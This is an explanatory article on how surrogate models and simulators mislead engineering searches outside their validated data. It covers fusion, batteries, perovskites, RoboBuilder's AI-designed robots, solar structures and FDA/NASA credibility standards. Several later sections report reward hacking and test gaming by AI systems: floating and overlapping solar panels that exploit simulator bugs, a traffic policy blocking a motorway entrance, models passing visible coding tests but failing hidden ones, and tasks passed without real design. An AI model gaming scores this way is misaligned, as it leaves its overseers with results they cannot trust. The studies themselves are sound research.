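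Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.353 between a generated pulse's distance from the training data and what they call the surrogate's error. They conclude that the surrogate gets slightly worse with novelty but doesn't break down. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because their error is the difference between the requested result and the surrogate's own prediction, with no comparison to LILAC. If a pulse exploited a mistake in the surrogate, the prediction would match the request and this error would be close to zero, however badly the pulse performed in LILAC.

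In a better test, the researchers took 60 pulses that were already good and asked for 10% more energy from each. The generator made 20 candidates for each pulse. The researchers chose the candidate with the highest predicted gain, provided that it used no more laser energy than the original, had a similar frequency pattern, and was predicted to reach the 10% target. When they ran the chosen pulses in LILAC, the average gain was 17.7%, and 86% of the pulses beat the target.

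About one in seven pulses missed a target that the surrogate had predicted they would reach. That is still a good result for designs meant to outperform their starting points, and it shows that a carefully restricted search can gain a lot. The distance measurements don't cover these 60 pulses, so it isn't clear how far from the data the search went to find them. The gains have also been shown only in LILAC simulations. The researchers adapted the system to records of 300 real laser shots, where the surrogate's error was 8%, but they have not yet fired any of the new pulses.

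### Cooling channels for batteries

Jeong, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels*, searched for better layouts of the coolant channel in a plate under an electric car's battery. A good layout keeps the plate at a low, even temperature and needs little pressure to push the coolant through. Their simulator solves the equations for flow and heat, which takes about ten minutes per layout on 64 processor cores. Their surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator, takes milliseconds and closely reproduces the simulator's overall score on the layouts they generated for training (*R*² of 0.994).

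When the surrogate's predicted pressure drop fell outside the range in its training data, its error was 3.2 to 3.4 times larger. A long search tends to move designs in that direction. In one version, a program repeatedly erased a random part of the channel, generated eight replacements and kept the best layout so far. Over 200 rounds, the surrogate's score fell from 1.417 to 0.131, where lower is better. Jeong and colleagues caution that late rounds push designs towards the edge of the training range. They checked 30 designs in the simulator for each of three sizes of erased region. This confirmed an improvement for the two larger sizes, but the difference for the smallest could easily have been chance.

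They also trained a program to choose which parts of the channel to change, and limited it to 20 edits. In 120 comparisons with random editing, the surrogate and the simulator agreed 116 times on which layout was better. This is strong evidence that the surrogate can rank designs after a short search. But the setup kept all 240 layouts inside the pressure range the surrogate was trained on, so the result is not evidence that it can rank layouts outside that range.

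A bug in the surrounding program can also take a surrogate outside its domain. In an early version of this system, the layouts given to the surrogate lacked the inlet and outlet channels that all its training layouts had. The program reported no error and the scores looked plausible, but they had almost no correlation (0.04) with the physics and reversed which editing method seemed better.

### Unfamiliar perovskites

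In the third case, the request itself took the search away from the data. *Enhanced Conditional Generation of Double Perovskite by Knowledge-Guided Language Model Feedback* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose double perovskites, a large family of crystals with possible uses in solar cells and batteries. In some runs, a surrogate predicted whether each compound would be stable. For those it predicted to be unstable, the language model received advice on which elements to change.

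The researchers made five requests and measured the proposed compounds' average distance from the ten nearest compounds in the surrogate's training data. Three requests, for halides, oxides and lead-free halides, gave distances of about 0.3 to 0.6. The other two, for compounds of sulphur or selenium and for oxides containing rare earths, gave about 1.6. The surrogate's F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.85 to 0.88 on the compounds closer to the training data and 0.4 to 0.5 on those farther away.

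The surrogate's bad predictions then led to worse designs. Quantum-mechanical calculations showed that, for the two unfamiliar requests, runs with the surrogate produced less stable compounds than runs without it. Lee and colleagues measured stability by a compound's energy above that of the most stable competing compounds, and counted anything below 0.05 electronvolts (eV) per atom as at least nearly stable. For the sulphur and selenium request, one set of runs with the surrogate averaged 0.38 eV per atom, while a set without it averaged 0.19.

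That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the runs without the surrogate also used a chemical rule for stability that the other runs lacked. The benefit on familiar compounds is uncertain too, since the paper describes the difference there as marginal in its results but as a substantial improvement in its conclusion. The drop in the surrogate's accuracy is a more reliable finding. An evaluator could have anticipated it from the distances alone, before running any quantum-mechanical calculations.

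### Limits, penalties and conservative surrogates

A designer can set a fixed limit on the search, such as a maximum distance from the data or, in the glider study, a minimum confidence along the flight path. In the one-parameter example, a limit at the edge of the data gives a design with a performance of 21, compared with the best possible 25. The limit also rules out every new value of *x*.

An applicability domain can limit the search for new molecules by requiring them to resemble known ones in structure or in basic properties such as size, or by banning troublesome fragments. Some definitions of the domain allow many more implausible molecules than others. Stricter definitions usually give molecules that chemists find more reasonable, but that isn't evidence that the molecules are active.

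A distance penalty is more gradual. The search maximises the prediction minus a penalty that grows with distance from the data. With a penalty based on the squared distance from the middle of the data, the score in the example becomes

*7x + 1.5 − w(x − 1.5)²*

where the designer chooses the weight *w*. The table shows the design that each weight selects when *x* can go up to 10. The predictions exclude the penalty.

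| Weight *w* | Chosen *x* | Predicted performance | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 71.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 61.0 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 36.5 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 2.375 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

A weight of 1 gives the best design because the penalty then grows exactly as fast as the surrogate's error. The engineers could choose it deliberately only if they already knew how the line fails beyond 3. An evaluator who judged the method by the accuracy of its predictions would choose a weight of 4, which makes the prediction almost perfect but gives a worse design than one the engineers have already tested.

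Conservative surrogates build the caution into training. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a neural network to minimise

*squared error on the data + α × (average prediction at designs found by search − average prediction at known designs)*

During training, the program runs gradient ascent on the network to find designs with high predicted scores, and the second term lowers those scores. A larger *α* makes the network predict lower scores for designs away from the data.

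Lowering the prediction at 10 requires a flexible surrogate. A straight line would have to tilt, which would spoil its fit between 0 and 3, but a neural network can fit the data and then bend downwards. However, no measurement beyond 3 determines where it bends. If its predictions peak at 3.5, the search will miss the better design at 5, and if they peak at 8, the search will still go too far. Kim and colleagues describe methods that work from a fixed dataset as generally conservative, because they can't correct a mistake with a new measurement.

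The fusion generator shows directly that optimisation can reduce variety. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues varied how heavily its training weighted reproducing known pulses against achieving the requested result. They measured how much the pulses for a single request differed from one another, on a scale where randomly chosen test pulses differ by about 1.9.

| Weight on known pulses | Weight on requested result | Difference between pulses |
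|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.66 |

The generator failed to learn physically workable pulses when known pulses had no weight, so some weight was necessary. But the strongest weighting removed most of the variety that makes a generator useful. A varied set of pulses isn't necessarily novel, since it could consist of close copies of different known pulses.

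A constraint can also push designs in an unintended direction. The chemical rule in the perovskite study uses the sizes of a compound's ions to estimate whether its crystal structure will be stable, and compounds with small negative ions pass more easily. When Lee and colleagues added the rule, the language model shifted towards fluorides, which it had rarely proposed before. Rejections rose from 0.6 to 6.1 for each accepted compound, and reached 27.7 for sulphur and selenium compounds. A few of the final compounds weren't of the requested type. The rule still seems to have been worthwhile, because the share of stable or nearly stable compounds rose from about 48% to 54%.

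### Retraining during the search

Designers can also retrain the surrogate as the search moves. In *Autofocused Oracles for Model-Based Design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) do this without any new measurements. They give each known design a weight,

*weight = (how often the search now proposes such a design) / (how common it is in the data)*

and refit the surrogate with these weights. Designs like the ones that the search currently favours therefore count for more.

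In the one-parameter example, a simple version would refit the line using only designs between 2 and 3, the data nearest to where the search is heading. The new line is about 5*x* + 6.2. At 6 it predicts 36.2, closer to the true 24 than the original line's 43.5. But the new line also keeps rising, so the search still goes to 10, where the line predicts 56.2.

Reweighting doesn't exclude any designs, so it restricts novelty very little, but it makes the fit less precise because a few designs now determine most of it. It also helps less as the search moves further from the data, because there are fewer relevant designs to weight, and far outside the data no set of weights can supply the missing information.

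New measurements can expose the model's error and help correct it. Suppose the engineers build the design at 6 and measure 24, far below the predicted 43.5. They now know that the line fails, and they have a point on the other side of the peak. A parabola through their results at 0, 3 and 6 has its maximum at 5, which is the best design. One test outside the data was enough here only because the true curve is a parabola and the measurements have no noise.

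According to Kim and colleagues, a designer who can order new measurements should look for designs that are both promising and uncertain, because testing them improves the surrogate most, whereas a designer with a fixed dataset should avoid uncertain designs. A novel design can therefore be worth testing in the next experiment even if it would be a bad choice for the final product.

Retraining on new measurements restricts the novelty of designs least but takes the most time and money. It also has to continue as the search moves, because correcting one overestimate may lead the search to another. Retraining on new simulator runs instead would not close the gap between the simulator and the real world.

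### Benchmark results

Researchers often compare these methods on Design-Bench, a collection of design problems with fixed datasets. Each method proposes designs without any new measurements, and the benchmark then scores them. In 2026, Qian and colleagues tested 25 methods on five of its tasks, and their own method had the best average rank, 3.1. It links known designs into sequences of gradually improving designs, trains a generator on those sequences, and then picks a varied set of candidates. When they used their sequences in three earlier methods, the results improved in almost every case.

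An average rank of 3.1 means even the leading method was beaten on some tasks, so a designer can't assume it will be the best choice for a new problem. The comparison also comes from the developers of the winning method. Ranks show which method found better designs, but not how far the surrogate overestimated them, so a method could come first even if it predicted a performance of 43.5 for a design that achieves 24.

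The benchmark's own scores may not be reliable for novel designs either. In Design-Bench's superconductor task, the "true" values come from a random forest trained on measured materials. Forests can't predict values beyond those in their training data, so this one could never score a record-breaking superconductor correctly. Some other benchmarks use mathematical formulas, which give exact answers for any design, but Kim and colleagues warn that these are often too smooth to represent real problems. Changing one amino acid can abruptly alter what a protein does, whereas the parabola in this section changes gradually, so a designer has plenty of room to stop between 3 and 7.

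## Whether more capable designers go further outside the validated domain

A designer that can examine more designs has more opportunities to leave the validated domain, as the one-parameter search in the previous section did when it could reach 10. But designers also differ in how much physics they know. An engineer who knows that a certain joint tends to pull apart can avoid relying on it, even if the simulator models it as unbreakable.

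"More capable" can mean better at searching or better at physics, and the two may have opposite effects on the real pass rate. There is little direct evidence, because getting it requires building the designs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also passes on a real robot.

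### Wider search and better physical knowledge

Suppose a designer tries candidates one at a time and submits the first that passes in simulation. Let *g* be the share of candidates that pass in simulation and would also work in reality, and *f* the share that pass only because of an error in the simulator. Then

*real pass rate = g/(g + f)*

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. A longer search makes the designer more likely to find a passing design, but on any one task it doesn't change the chance that a passing design works.

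It does change which tasks the designer passes. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Of 10,000 candidates for an easy task, 90 work and 10 are false passes. Of 10,000 candidates for a hard task, 1 works and 4 are false passes. The table compares three designers. Better knowledge of physics gives the third ten times as many working candidates as the others, with the same number of false passes.

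| Designer | Easy tasks passed in simulation | Hard tasks passed in simulation | Real pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries 100 candidates | 63% | 5% | 85% |
| Tries 10,000 candidates | 100% | 99% | 55% |
| Tries 100 candidates, knows more physics | 100% | 13% | 96% |

The wider search lowers the share of passes that are real from 85% to 55%, because most of its extra passes are on hard tasks, where four in five passes are false. It still finds almost twice as many working designs as the narrow search. The designer who knows more physics finds about as many working designs as the wide search, with far fewer failures.

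The example assumes that designers stop at the first design that passes. A designer that keeps looking for the highest score will also tend to pick designs that the simulator overestimates within a single task. The example also assumes that a designer's knowledge doesn't change the number of false passes. A designer that knows where the simulator is wrong could avoid those errors if its goal is a working design, or exploit them if its goal is a high score.

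A design far from the validation data may still work, so a useful study has to measure both how far designs are from that data and how often they fail.

### Fifteen robots that failed

The closest thing to such a study is *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It asked four AI coding agents to design small robots from toy-brick parts and motors. Two agents ran on Anthropic's models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two on OpenAI's (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol). The robots had to cross ten obstacles, including a ramp, a rope and a seesaw, at three levels of difficulty. They followed a fixed sequence of motor commands, with no sensors or steering.

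Each agent had 30 simulations to find a passing design for an obstacle. If it failed, it had 30 more and could add a 3D-printed part. The agents also looked for lighter and faster designs, and for one robot that could cross every obstacle. In total they ran 16,427 simulations of 12,774 different robots, and the researchers built 135 robots by hand.

The first simulator used friction, joint strengths and motor data from public sources and estimates. Fifteen designs passed in it, but when the researchers built all fifteen and ran them 44 times, none crossed the real course. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh.

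This result isn't evidence of drift. Nobody had compared the simulator with a real robot, so there was no validated domain for the designs to leave. Even an ordinary design might have failed.

Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator, first by requesting simple bench tests, such as hanging weights from a pinned joint, which showed that a friction pin holds 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the assumed 24.5. It also compared videos of real runs with their simulations, adjusted constants and added missing physics, such as joints that release under overload and chains that skip teeth. It kept a change only if the simulator reproduced the training videos and remained accurate on a separate set of validation videos.

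The researchers then built the 86 designs that passed in the improved simulator, and 57 of them (66%) crossed the real course. The success rate was 77% at the easiest level, 68% at the middle level and 42% at the hardest.

Results from other projects fall in a similar range. According to Li and colleagues, programs from a system called ReSkill succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones, and another system, Agentic RSR, solved 10 tasks in simulation and 8 of those on a real robot. Both systems first rebuilt the real scene in the simulator. Neither result comes from a comparison of designers of different ability.

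### Why 9 out of 10 became 2 out of 3

The improved simulator had correctly predicted the outcome of 9 of the 10 validation runs. That figure counts correct predictions of both success and failure, while the real pass rate of 66% covers only predicted successes. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that the simulator's accuracy collapsed.

Suppose eight of ten robots fail in reality, and a simulator correctly predicts seven of those failures and both successes. The simulator is right about nine of the ten robots, but only two of the three it predicted would succeed do so in reality, a real pass rate of 67%.

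The designs were also selected differently from the robots in the validation runs. The agents revised their designs until they passed in the improved simulator, which favours designs that benefit from its remaining errors. The validation robots could not have been selected this way, because the simulator wasn't yet in its final form.

The 9 out of 10 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The validation runs influenced which changes Opus 5.5 kept, so they were not fully independent of the calibration. And with only ten runs, a simulator that is right just 66% of the time would still get at least 9 right about one time in ten.

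### Real pass rates by agent

The next table shows how many of each agent's simulated passes crossed the real course. Each agent attempted 30 tasks.

| Agent | Passes in simulation | Crossed, easiest level | Crossed, middle level | Crossed, hardest level | Real pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 24 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 74% |
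| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 61% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 69% |

There is no sign that agents with more simulated passes had a higher or lower real pass rate. Sonnet 5.5 passed far fewer tasks in simulation than the other agents, but its real pass rate is in the middle. The largest gap between two agents is 13 percentage points, which chance could easily produce with about 20 robots per agent. Differences in task difficulty don't explain much of the variation. If every agent's passes had the same mix of difficulty levels, the rates would be 64%, 73%, 62% and 67%, in the order of the table.

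These agents seem to differ more in knowledge than in how widely they search. Opus 5.5 passed with its first concept in 57% of its runs, while Sonnet 5.5 tried the most concepts and passed the fewest tasks. Nehme and colleagues suggest that the strongest agent's main advantage is its built-in engineering knowledge. In the example with three designers, better knowledge raised the real pass rate, but RoboBuilder shows no such effect. However, all four agents are recent and strong, each attempted every task only once, and a sample this small could miss a moderate effect.

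A real pass rate also doesn't account for designs that fail in simulation but would work in reality. The researchers mostly didn't build those, but they ran the four all-purpose robots on all ten obstacles. Two crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation, and the other two crossed one fewer.

### Redesign after a failure

At the two easier levels, 49 of 67 designs (73%) crossed the real course. Nehme and colleagues sent each of the 18 failures back to the agent that had designed the robot, with the videos. The agent could make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator, provided that the corrected copy reproduced the old design's real failure. For example, Opus 5.5 saw its robot's spoked wheels spinning against a bump and lowered the friction of hard plastic on the bump from 0.39 to 0.30. The agent then looked for a new design, which also had to pass at least three of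 five simulations with slightly different conditions.

After one round, 13 of the 18 failures had a replacement that crossed, which raised the share from 73% to 93%.

| Agent | Before redesign | After redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71% | 88% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 100% |

The videos may have helped less than these figures suggest. The redesigns fixed 72% of the failures, which is almost exactly the original designs' success rate. A second attempt at each failed task with the same odds as the first would also have raised the overall share to about 93%. The videos probably did help, since the failed tasks were probably harder than average, but no agents redesigned their robots without the videos for comparison.

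The researchers also didn't separate the benefit of correcting the simulator from that of just seeing what went wrong. Each correction was based on one failure, and nobody checked it against other filmed runs. The 93% therefore shows that agents can recover from a failure they have seen, but not that the next unfamiliar design would be any more reliable.

### Novelty and difficulty in RoboBuilder

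RoboBuilder's novelty score measures how much a robot differs from those generated by simple search programs, not drift. Nehme and colleagues described each robot by features such as its mass, wheels, gearing and speed, then measured its average distance from the five nearest search-generated robots, in units of the typical spacing between those robots. The agents' robots scored from 8.1 to 9.3, so they were very different from the search programs' wheeled and tracked vehicles.

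Drift would be a robot's distance from the robots used to calibrate and validate the simulator. A walking robot could be far from every vehicle in the search programs' set but close to a walking robot in the calibration videos, so even a very high novelty score doesn't show that a robot was outside the simulator's validated domain.

The drop from 68% to 42% at the hardest level could be a sign of drift, if higher walls and wider gaps force agents to use stranger mechanisms. But it could also happen without drift, because harder obstacles and shorter time limits leave less room for error, so a small mistake in the simulator that wouldn't matter on an easy course could turn a pass into a failure.

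Another measurement gives a little evidence against the first explanation. The researchers compared images of the agents' passing designs with images of a basic example car. The average distance was 0.20 at the easiest level and 0.26 at the other two. The designs looked no less like the car at the hardest level than at the middle one, yet far fewer of them worked. However, appearance is a poor guide to the loads on a robot's joints.

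Some failures had little to do with the simulator's physics. The researchers attribute several to uneven assembly, drivetrains built too tightly and small differences between the real and simulated courses. If we randomly pick one robot that crossed and one that failed, the one that crossed has fewer pieces about two-thirds of the time. Complicated robots may fail more often partly because they have more pieces that can be assembled incorrectly.

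A comparison between the agents and much weaker designers might have helped, but the weaker designers produced almost nothing to build. Random search and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates its best designs, had the same parts and 30 simulations per task, and passed no tasks. With 300 simulations each, they passed 3 of 20 runs at the easiest level.

The researchers also built only one of the robots most likely to exploit the simulator, those made lighter or faster after they had already passed. It was a lightweight Sonnet 5.5 design, and it failed. More than two-thirds of the simulations went into this optimization, the kind of prolonged search described as a concern in the previous section. Opus 5.5 cut its crossing times to a median of 22% of the original, compared with 32% to 58% for the other agents.

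### Floating solar panels

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a search for three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that collect more sunlight than a flat one. A language model repeatedly edited a program that generates the shape, seeking a higher score, and a simulator calculated how much energy each shape would collect in Boston on 21 June. The simulator traced rays between the panels and the sun at six-minute intervals and checked whether other panels were in the way.

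The first search found designs that collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel. They had tiers of panels floating in the air, and sunlight could pass underneath to reach the panels below. The researchers used a coding agent to find the problem and add a check. The check starts from the panels touching the ground and moves to any panel that shares a corner with one already reached. It heavily penalises a design if any panels remain unreached.

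The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The ray tracer failed to detect surfaces that were very close together, so light passed through solid panels and the simulator counted it several times. Some designs also had panels outside the permitted area, which kept them out of shadow. The researchers added penalties for overlaps and enforced the boundary.

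After these changes, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, but only 2.9% more than an open cube with the same panel area, a shape researchers had proposed in 2012. Brenner and colleagues report only simulated results, and their simulator leaves out diffuse light from the sky and some electrical losses, so a real structure might not keep such a small advantage. The connection check is also fairly crude, since two panels that touch at a single corner count as attached.

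Neither of the main exploits is a clear case of physics beyond the validated domain. One relied on a software defect in the ray tracer. The other used floating panels, which might really collect that much light if something could hold them up, but the environment had no rule about structural support. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses such cases as reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score highly. It distinguishes flawed scores from environments with bugs or missing constraints, and both exploits belong to the second group.

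The case also shows that knowledge doesn't help if the search doesn't use it. Most language models can explain why a solar panel needs a support, but this search kept designs for their score alone. In RoboBuilder, by contrast, the agents were told that someone would build the robot and that tyre slip and battery level would vary. Differences in instructions could therefore mask differences in ability or be mistaken for them. Brenner and colleagues didn't run a weaker designer on the same problem, so their study can't show whether one would have found fewer exploits.

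### Evidence from reward models and coding tests

Researchers have studied the effect of capability more directly in AI training, where testing the result takes few resources. Developers often train an AI system, called the policy, to get a high score. The score may come from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate the policy's output. The policy corresponds to the designer and the reward model to the surrogate.

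In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on scores they had deliberately made slightly wrong, varying the policies' size, training time and other factors that affect capability. More capable policies often scored higher but did worse on the intended goal, and sometimes behaviour changed suddenly as capability increased. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, a larger policy learned to block a motorway entrance, so that cars already on the motorway kept moving quickly while others waited to join.

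In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by contrast, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that a larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. They trained policies against small reward models and used a larger reward model to stand in for people's real preferences. As training continued, the score from the small reward model kept rising, while the score from the larger one rose and then fell. The larger policy also gained less from this training than the smaller one. Their results suggest that how hard a system optimises matters more than its size, although they compared only two policy sizes.

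More recent work on robots also suggests that what a system optimises matters. Li and colleagues describe a study called CriticHack, in which training a robot policy against a learned reward model raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised its rate of handling the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success increased those errors by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

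A second study in the survey, by Guan and colleagues (2026), suggests how both predictions about capability could be partly right. They improved a simulated robot controller, raising its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. A separate AI model judged the results from images and sometimes accepted failures in which the object was left hovering over a tray. These accepted failures fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. But the remaining hovering failures were harder to spot, and the judge accepted half of them, compared with 31% before.

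Coding tests offer another comparison, because a program can pass the tests its author can see and fail hidden ones, much as a robot can pass in simulation and fail on the course. *SpecBench* (2026) found that nearly all models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, but even the strongest still had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found that reward hacking became less common as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable. Developers may also have trained newer models specifically to avoid it, so ability may not be the only cause.

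Very weak models may not be able to cheat. In the coding environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a certain model size. Exploitation could therefore rise as models become able to find errors, then fall as they become able to do the task properly. None of these studies alone shows the whole pattern.

Task difficulty complicates this evidence, as it does in RoboBuilder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games with planted loopholes, and most of them cheated more often as the games became harder. If stronger designers take on harder tasks, they may exploit errors more often overall even if they do so less often on any given task.

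### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether capability increases drift, researchers would have to keep the simulator the same and change only the designer. RoboBuilder's parts and courses would be a good starting point. A better study could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the simulator and its calibration and validation data before any designer starts. Record the joint loads, speeds and other local conditions in every real run used for calibration or validation.
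2. Vary search and knowledge separately. One model could use 30, 300 and 3,000 simulations per task, while several models of different ability use 30 each.
3. Give every designer the same tasks, including some that the weakest can pass.
4. Calculate each design's drift before building it, by comparing the conditions in its simulation with those in the recorded runs.
5. Build a random sample of the designs that pass in simulation and a smaller sample of those that fail. The people who build and judge them shouldn't know which designer produced which robot.

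Researchers could then fit a statistical model to the designs that passed in simulation. If *p* is the chance that such a design works in reality, a simple version is

*log(p/(1 − p)) = task + β × drift + γ × knowledge*

where the task term allows for difficulty. If *β* is negative, designs further from the data fail more often. If *γ* is positive, designers with more knowledge fail less often at the same distance. Knowledge could also affect how far they drift in the first place, so the researchers should compare average drift between designers too. The same analysis would work for the number of simulations.

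Passing a task would also have to require real design ability. In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) tested seven language models on designing neutron-scattering instruments in one simulator and found nine ways to score without designing anything. They now reject a group of tasks if a single fixed answer passes too many of them, or if a rule that copies numbers from the instructions succeeds.

For some tasks, NeutronGym also checks results against a physical limit. Mirrors and guides can't increase the density of neutrons in position and direction, so the intensity at a detector can't exceed

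*I = Φ A Ω Δλ*

where *Φ* is the brightness of the source, *A* the detector's area, *Ω* the range of directions it accepts and *Δλ* the range of wavelengths. The program rejects any design that exceeds this limit by more than 10%. A similar limit would catch some false passes from any designer, but a design can stay below the limit and still be wrong. Ding and Do grade designs only in simulation, so their results can't show how often the designs would fail in reality.

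The main obstacle is the number of robots researchers would have to build. They would need about 350 from each of two designers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between real pass rates of 60% and 70%. RoboBuilder's robots took about 1.8 hours each to assemble, repair and test, so the comparison would take roughly 1,250 hours. Detecting a difference between 60% and 80% would take about 80 robots from each designer, or nearly 300 hours.

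One cheaper way to start is to build a sample of the 93 lightweight and 93 fast designs that the RoboBuilder agents produced, which would test whether prolonged optimisation lowers the real pass rate. Another is to let designers work in RoboBuilder's original simulator, then test their designs in the improved one instead of on the real course. That would allow thousands of comparisons without building anything, but it couldn't reveal errors caused by physics that both simulators leave out.

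## Deciding what evidence an out-of-domain design needs

Once a check flags a design, someone has to decide whether to accept, test or reject it. Engineering bodies have published procedures for working out what evidence that decision needs.

### Starting from the decision

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on the standard in its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (FDA, 2023). The guidance applies to simulators that solve physical equations and excludes purely statistical ones.

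Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, presented the guidance in a webinar of the same name. The engineer begins with a specific question about the device, not the simulator. For example, the question could be whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst squeezing that engineers expect. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The engineer then states the simulator's role in answering the question, and whether bench tests, animal studies or clinical data will also count as evidence.

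The third step is to assess the model risk, which combines how much harm a wrong decision could do with how heavily the decision relies on the simulator. The same prediction can therefore need very different amounts of evidence at different stages. Suppose a simulator predicts that a new implant won't crack. If engineers use the prediction to choose which of ten prototypes to build first, a mistake wastes one prototype, but if surgeons implant the device because of the prediction alone, a mistake could kill someone.

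An evaluator usually can't reduce the harm, but can reduce reliance on the simulator by adding other evidence. When a webinar participant asked whether simulation could entirely replace clinical testing for a device in the highest risk class, FDA staff (2024) replied that it could in theory but would be quite challenging in practice.

The engineer then plans what evidence to collect and how rigorous each part should be. Bench tests, for example, might use one sample, several samples, or enough for a statistical conclusion, and a higher risk calls for more rigour. The FDA recommends that companies justify the plan and discuss it with the agency before they collect the evidence. Afterwards, they have to judge whether the results are good enough.

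### What the standards say about extrapolation

NASA's current standard (revision B, 2024) allows extrapolation beyond the domain of validation but requires engineers to keep records that reveal it. They must record each simulator's permissible uses, "the purposes for which an M&S is formally allowed" (M&S stands for models and simulations). Five things determine those uses: the domain of validation, the domain in which engineers have verified the simulator, its limits, the assumptions and the intended use. The permissible uses are then the criteria for assessing any proposed new use. Engineers must also record each assumption, the reason for it and its consequences for the intended use.

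Under these rules, applying the Crater model to the foam that struck Columbia would clearly have counted as a new use, and someone would have had to justify the extrapolation.

Under V&V 40, engineers must assess how relevant the validation tests are to the intended use. But according to NAFEMS's *Credibility is everything*, the standard "will not specify the rigor required". The FDA likewise asks whether the evidence supports using the simulator for its stated purpose, given the risk, and leaves the answer to engineering and clinical judgement. Some organisations record that judgement using Sandia National Laboratories' Predictive Capability Maturity Model. As NAFEMS describes it, experts write down the distance from the validation data, how they treated each source of uncertainty, and the remaining risk.

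Szabó, in *Trustworthiness in simulation*, argues that the ASME and NASA standards certify that engineers carried out the right activities, but don't establish whether the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. His company sells simulation software, but the point is fair, because a team could complete every step and still misjudge the one difference that matters. Outside the validated domain, nobody has the measurements needed to replace that judgement with an error rate, so a written argument that others can challenge is probably the best available substitute.

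### Listing the differences

The most useful part of the procedure for a novel design comes from Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models*. They point out that engineers often can't validate a medical simulator in a setting close to its use, for ethical, technical or financial reasons. Their framework breaks the broad question of whether the evidence is relevant into narrower ones. An evaluator could apply it to a flagged design as follows:

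1. State the decision, and the harm if it is wrong.
2. Choose the validation tests that come closest to the intended use.
3. List every relevant difference between those tests and the intended use.
4. Judge whether each difference could change the answer.
5. For each one that could, name the evidence that would settle it.

A poster by Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues applies the framework to an implant whose wire lead can heat up in an MRI scanner. The main evidence comes from experiments with the new device in a phantom, an object that stands in for the human body. The differences they list between these experiments and scans of patients include men and women of various ages and builds in place of the phantom, the lead's path, and a whole scanner instead of only its radio-frequency coil.

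For the fourth step, the engineer can calculate how large an error would change the decision. Suppose the implant is allowed to heat tissue by at most 2 °C and the simulator predicts 0.8 °C. A difference matters only if it could add more than 1.2 °C. The engineer can run the simulator with many different lead paths, and if the hottest gives 1.0 °C, the path probably doesn't matter.

For differences that the simulator doesn't represent, such as the seawater around the bolted panels, the evaluator needs a measurement, a different simulator or knowledge from another source.

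### A stent redesigned by an AI agent

Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) provide a good test case in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the design of a magnesium stent, a tube of zigzag metal rings that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A surgical team crimps a stent onto a balloon, moves it to the narrowing and inflates the balloon. Damage begins at the crowns, the turns of the zigzag, where the metal bends most.

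The agent could change about 1,650 numbers describing the stent's shape. It could run up to 15 simulations, including one of the original design, and each took about two hours. It had to lower the strain in the most strained crowns without using more metal, holding the vessel open less widely, or letting the stent shorten more as it expanded. The score was the strain that only 6 of the 60 crowns exceeded. The agent lowered it by 32%, from 0.160 to 0.109, while an established shape-optimisation program with the same starting point and simulation limit lowered it by 10%. The agent's calls to the AI model cost about $19.

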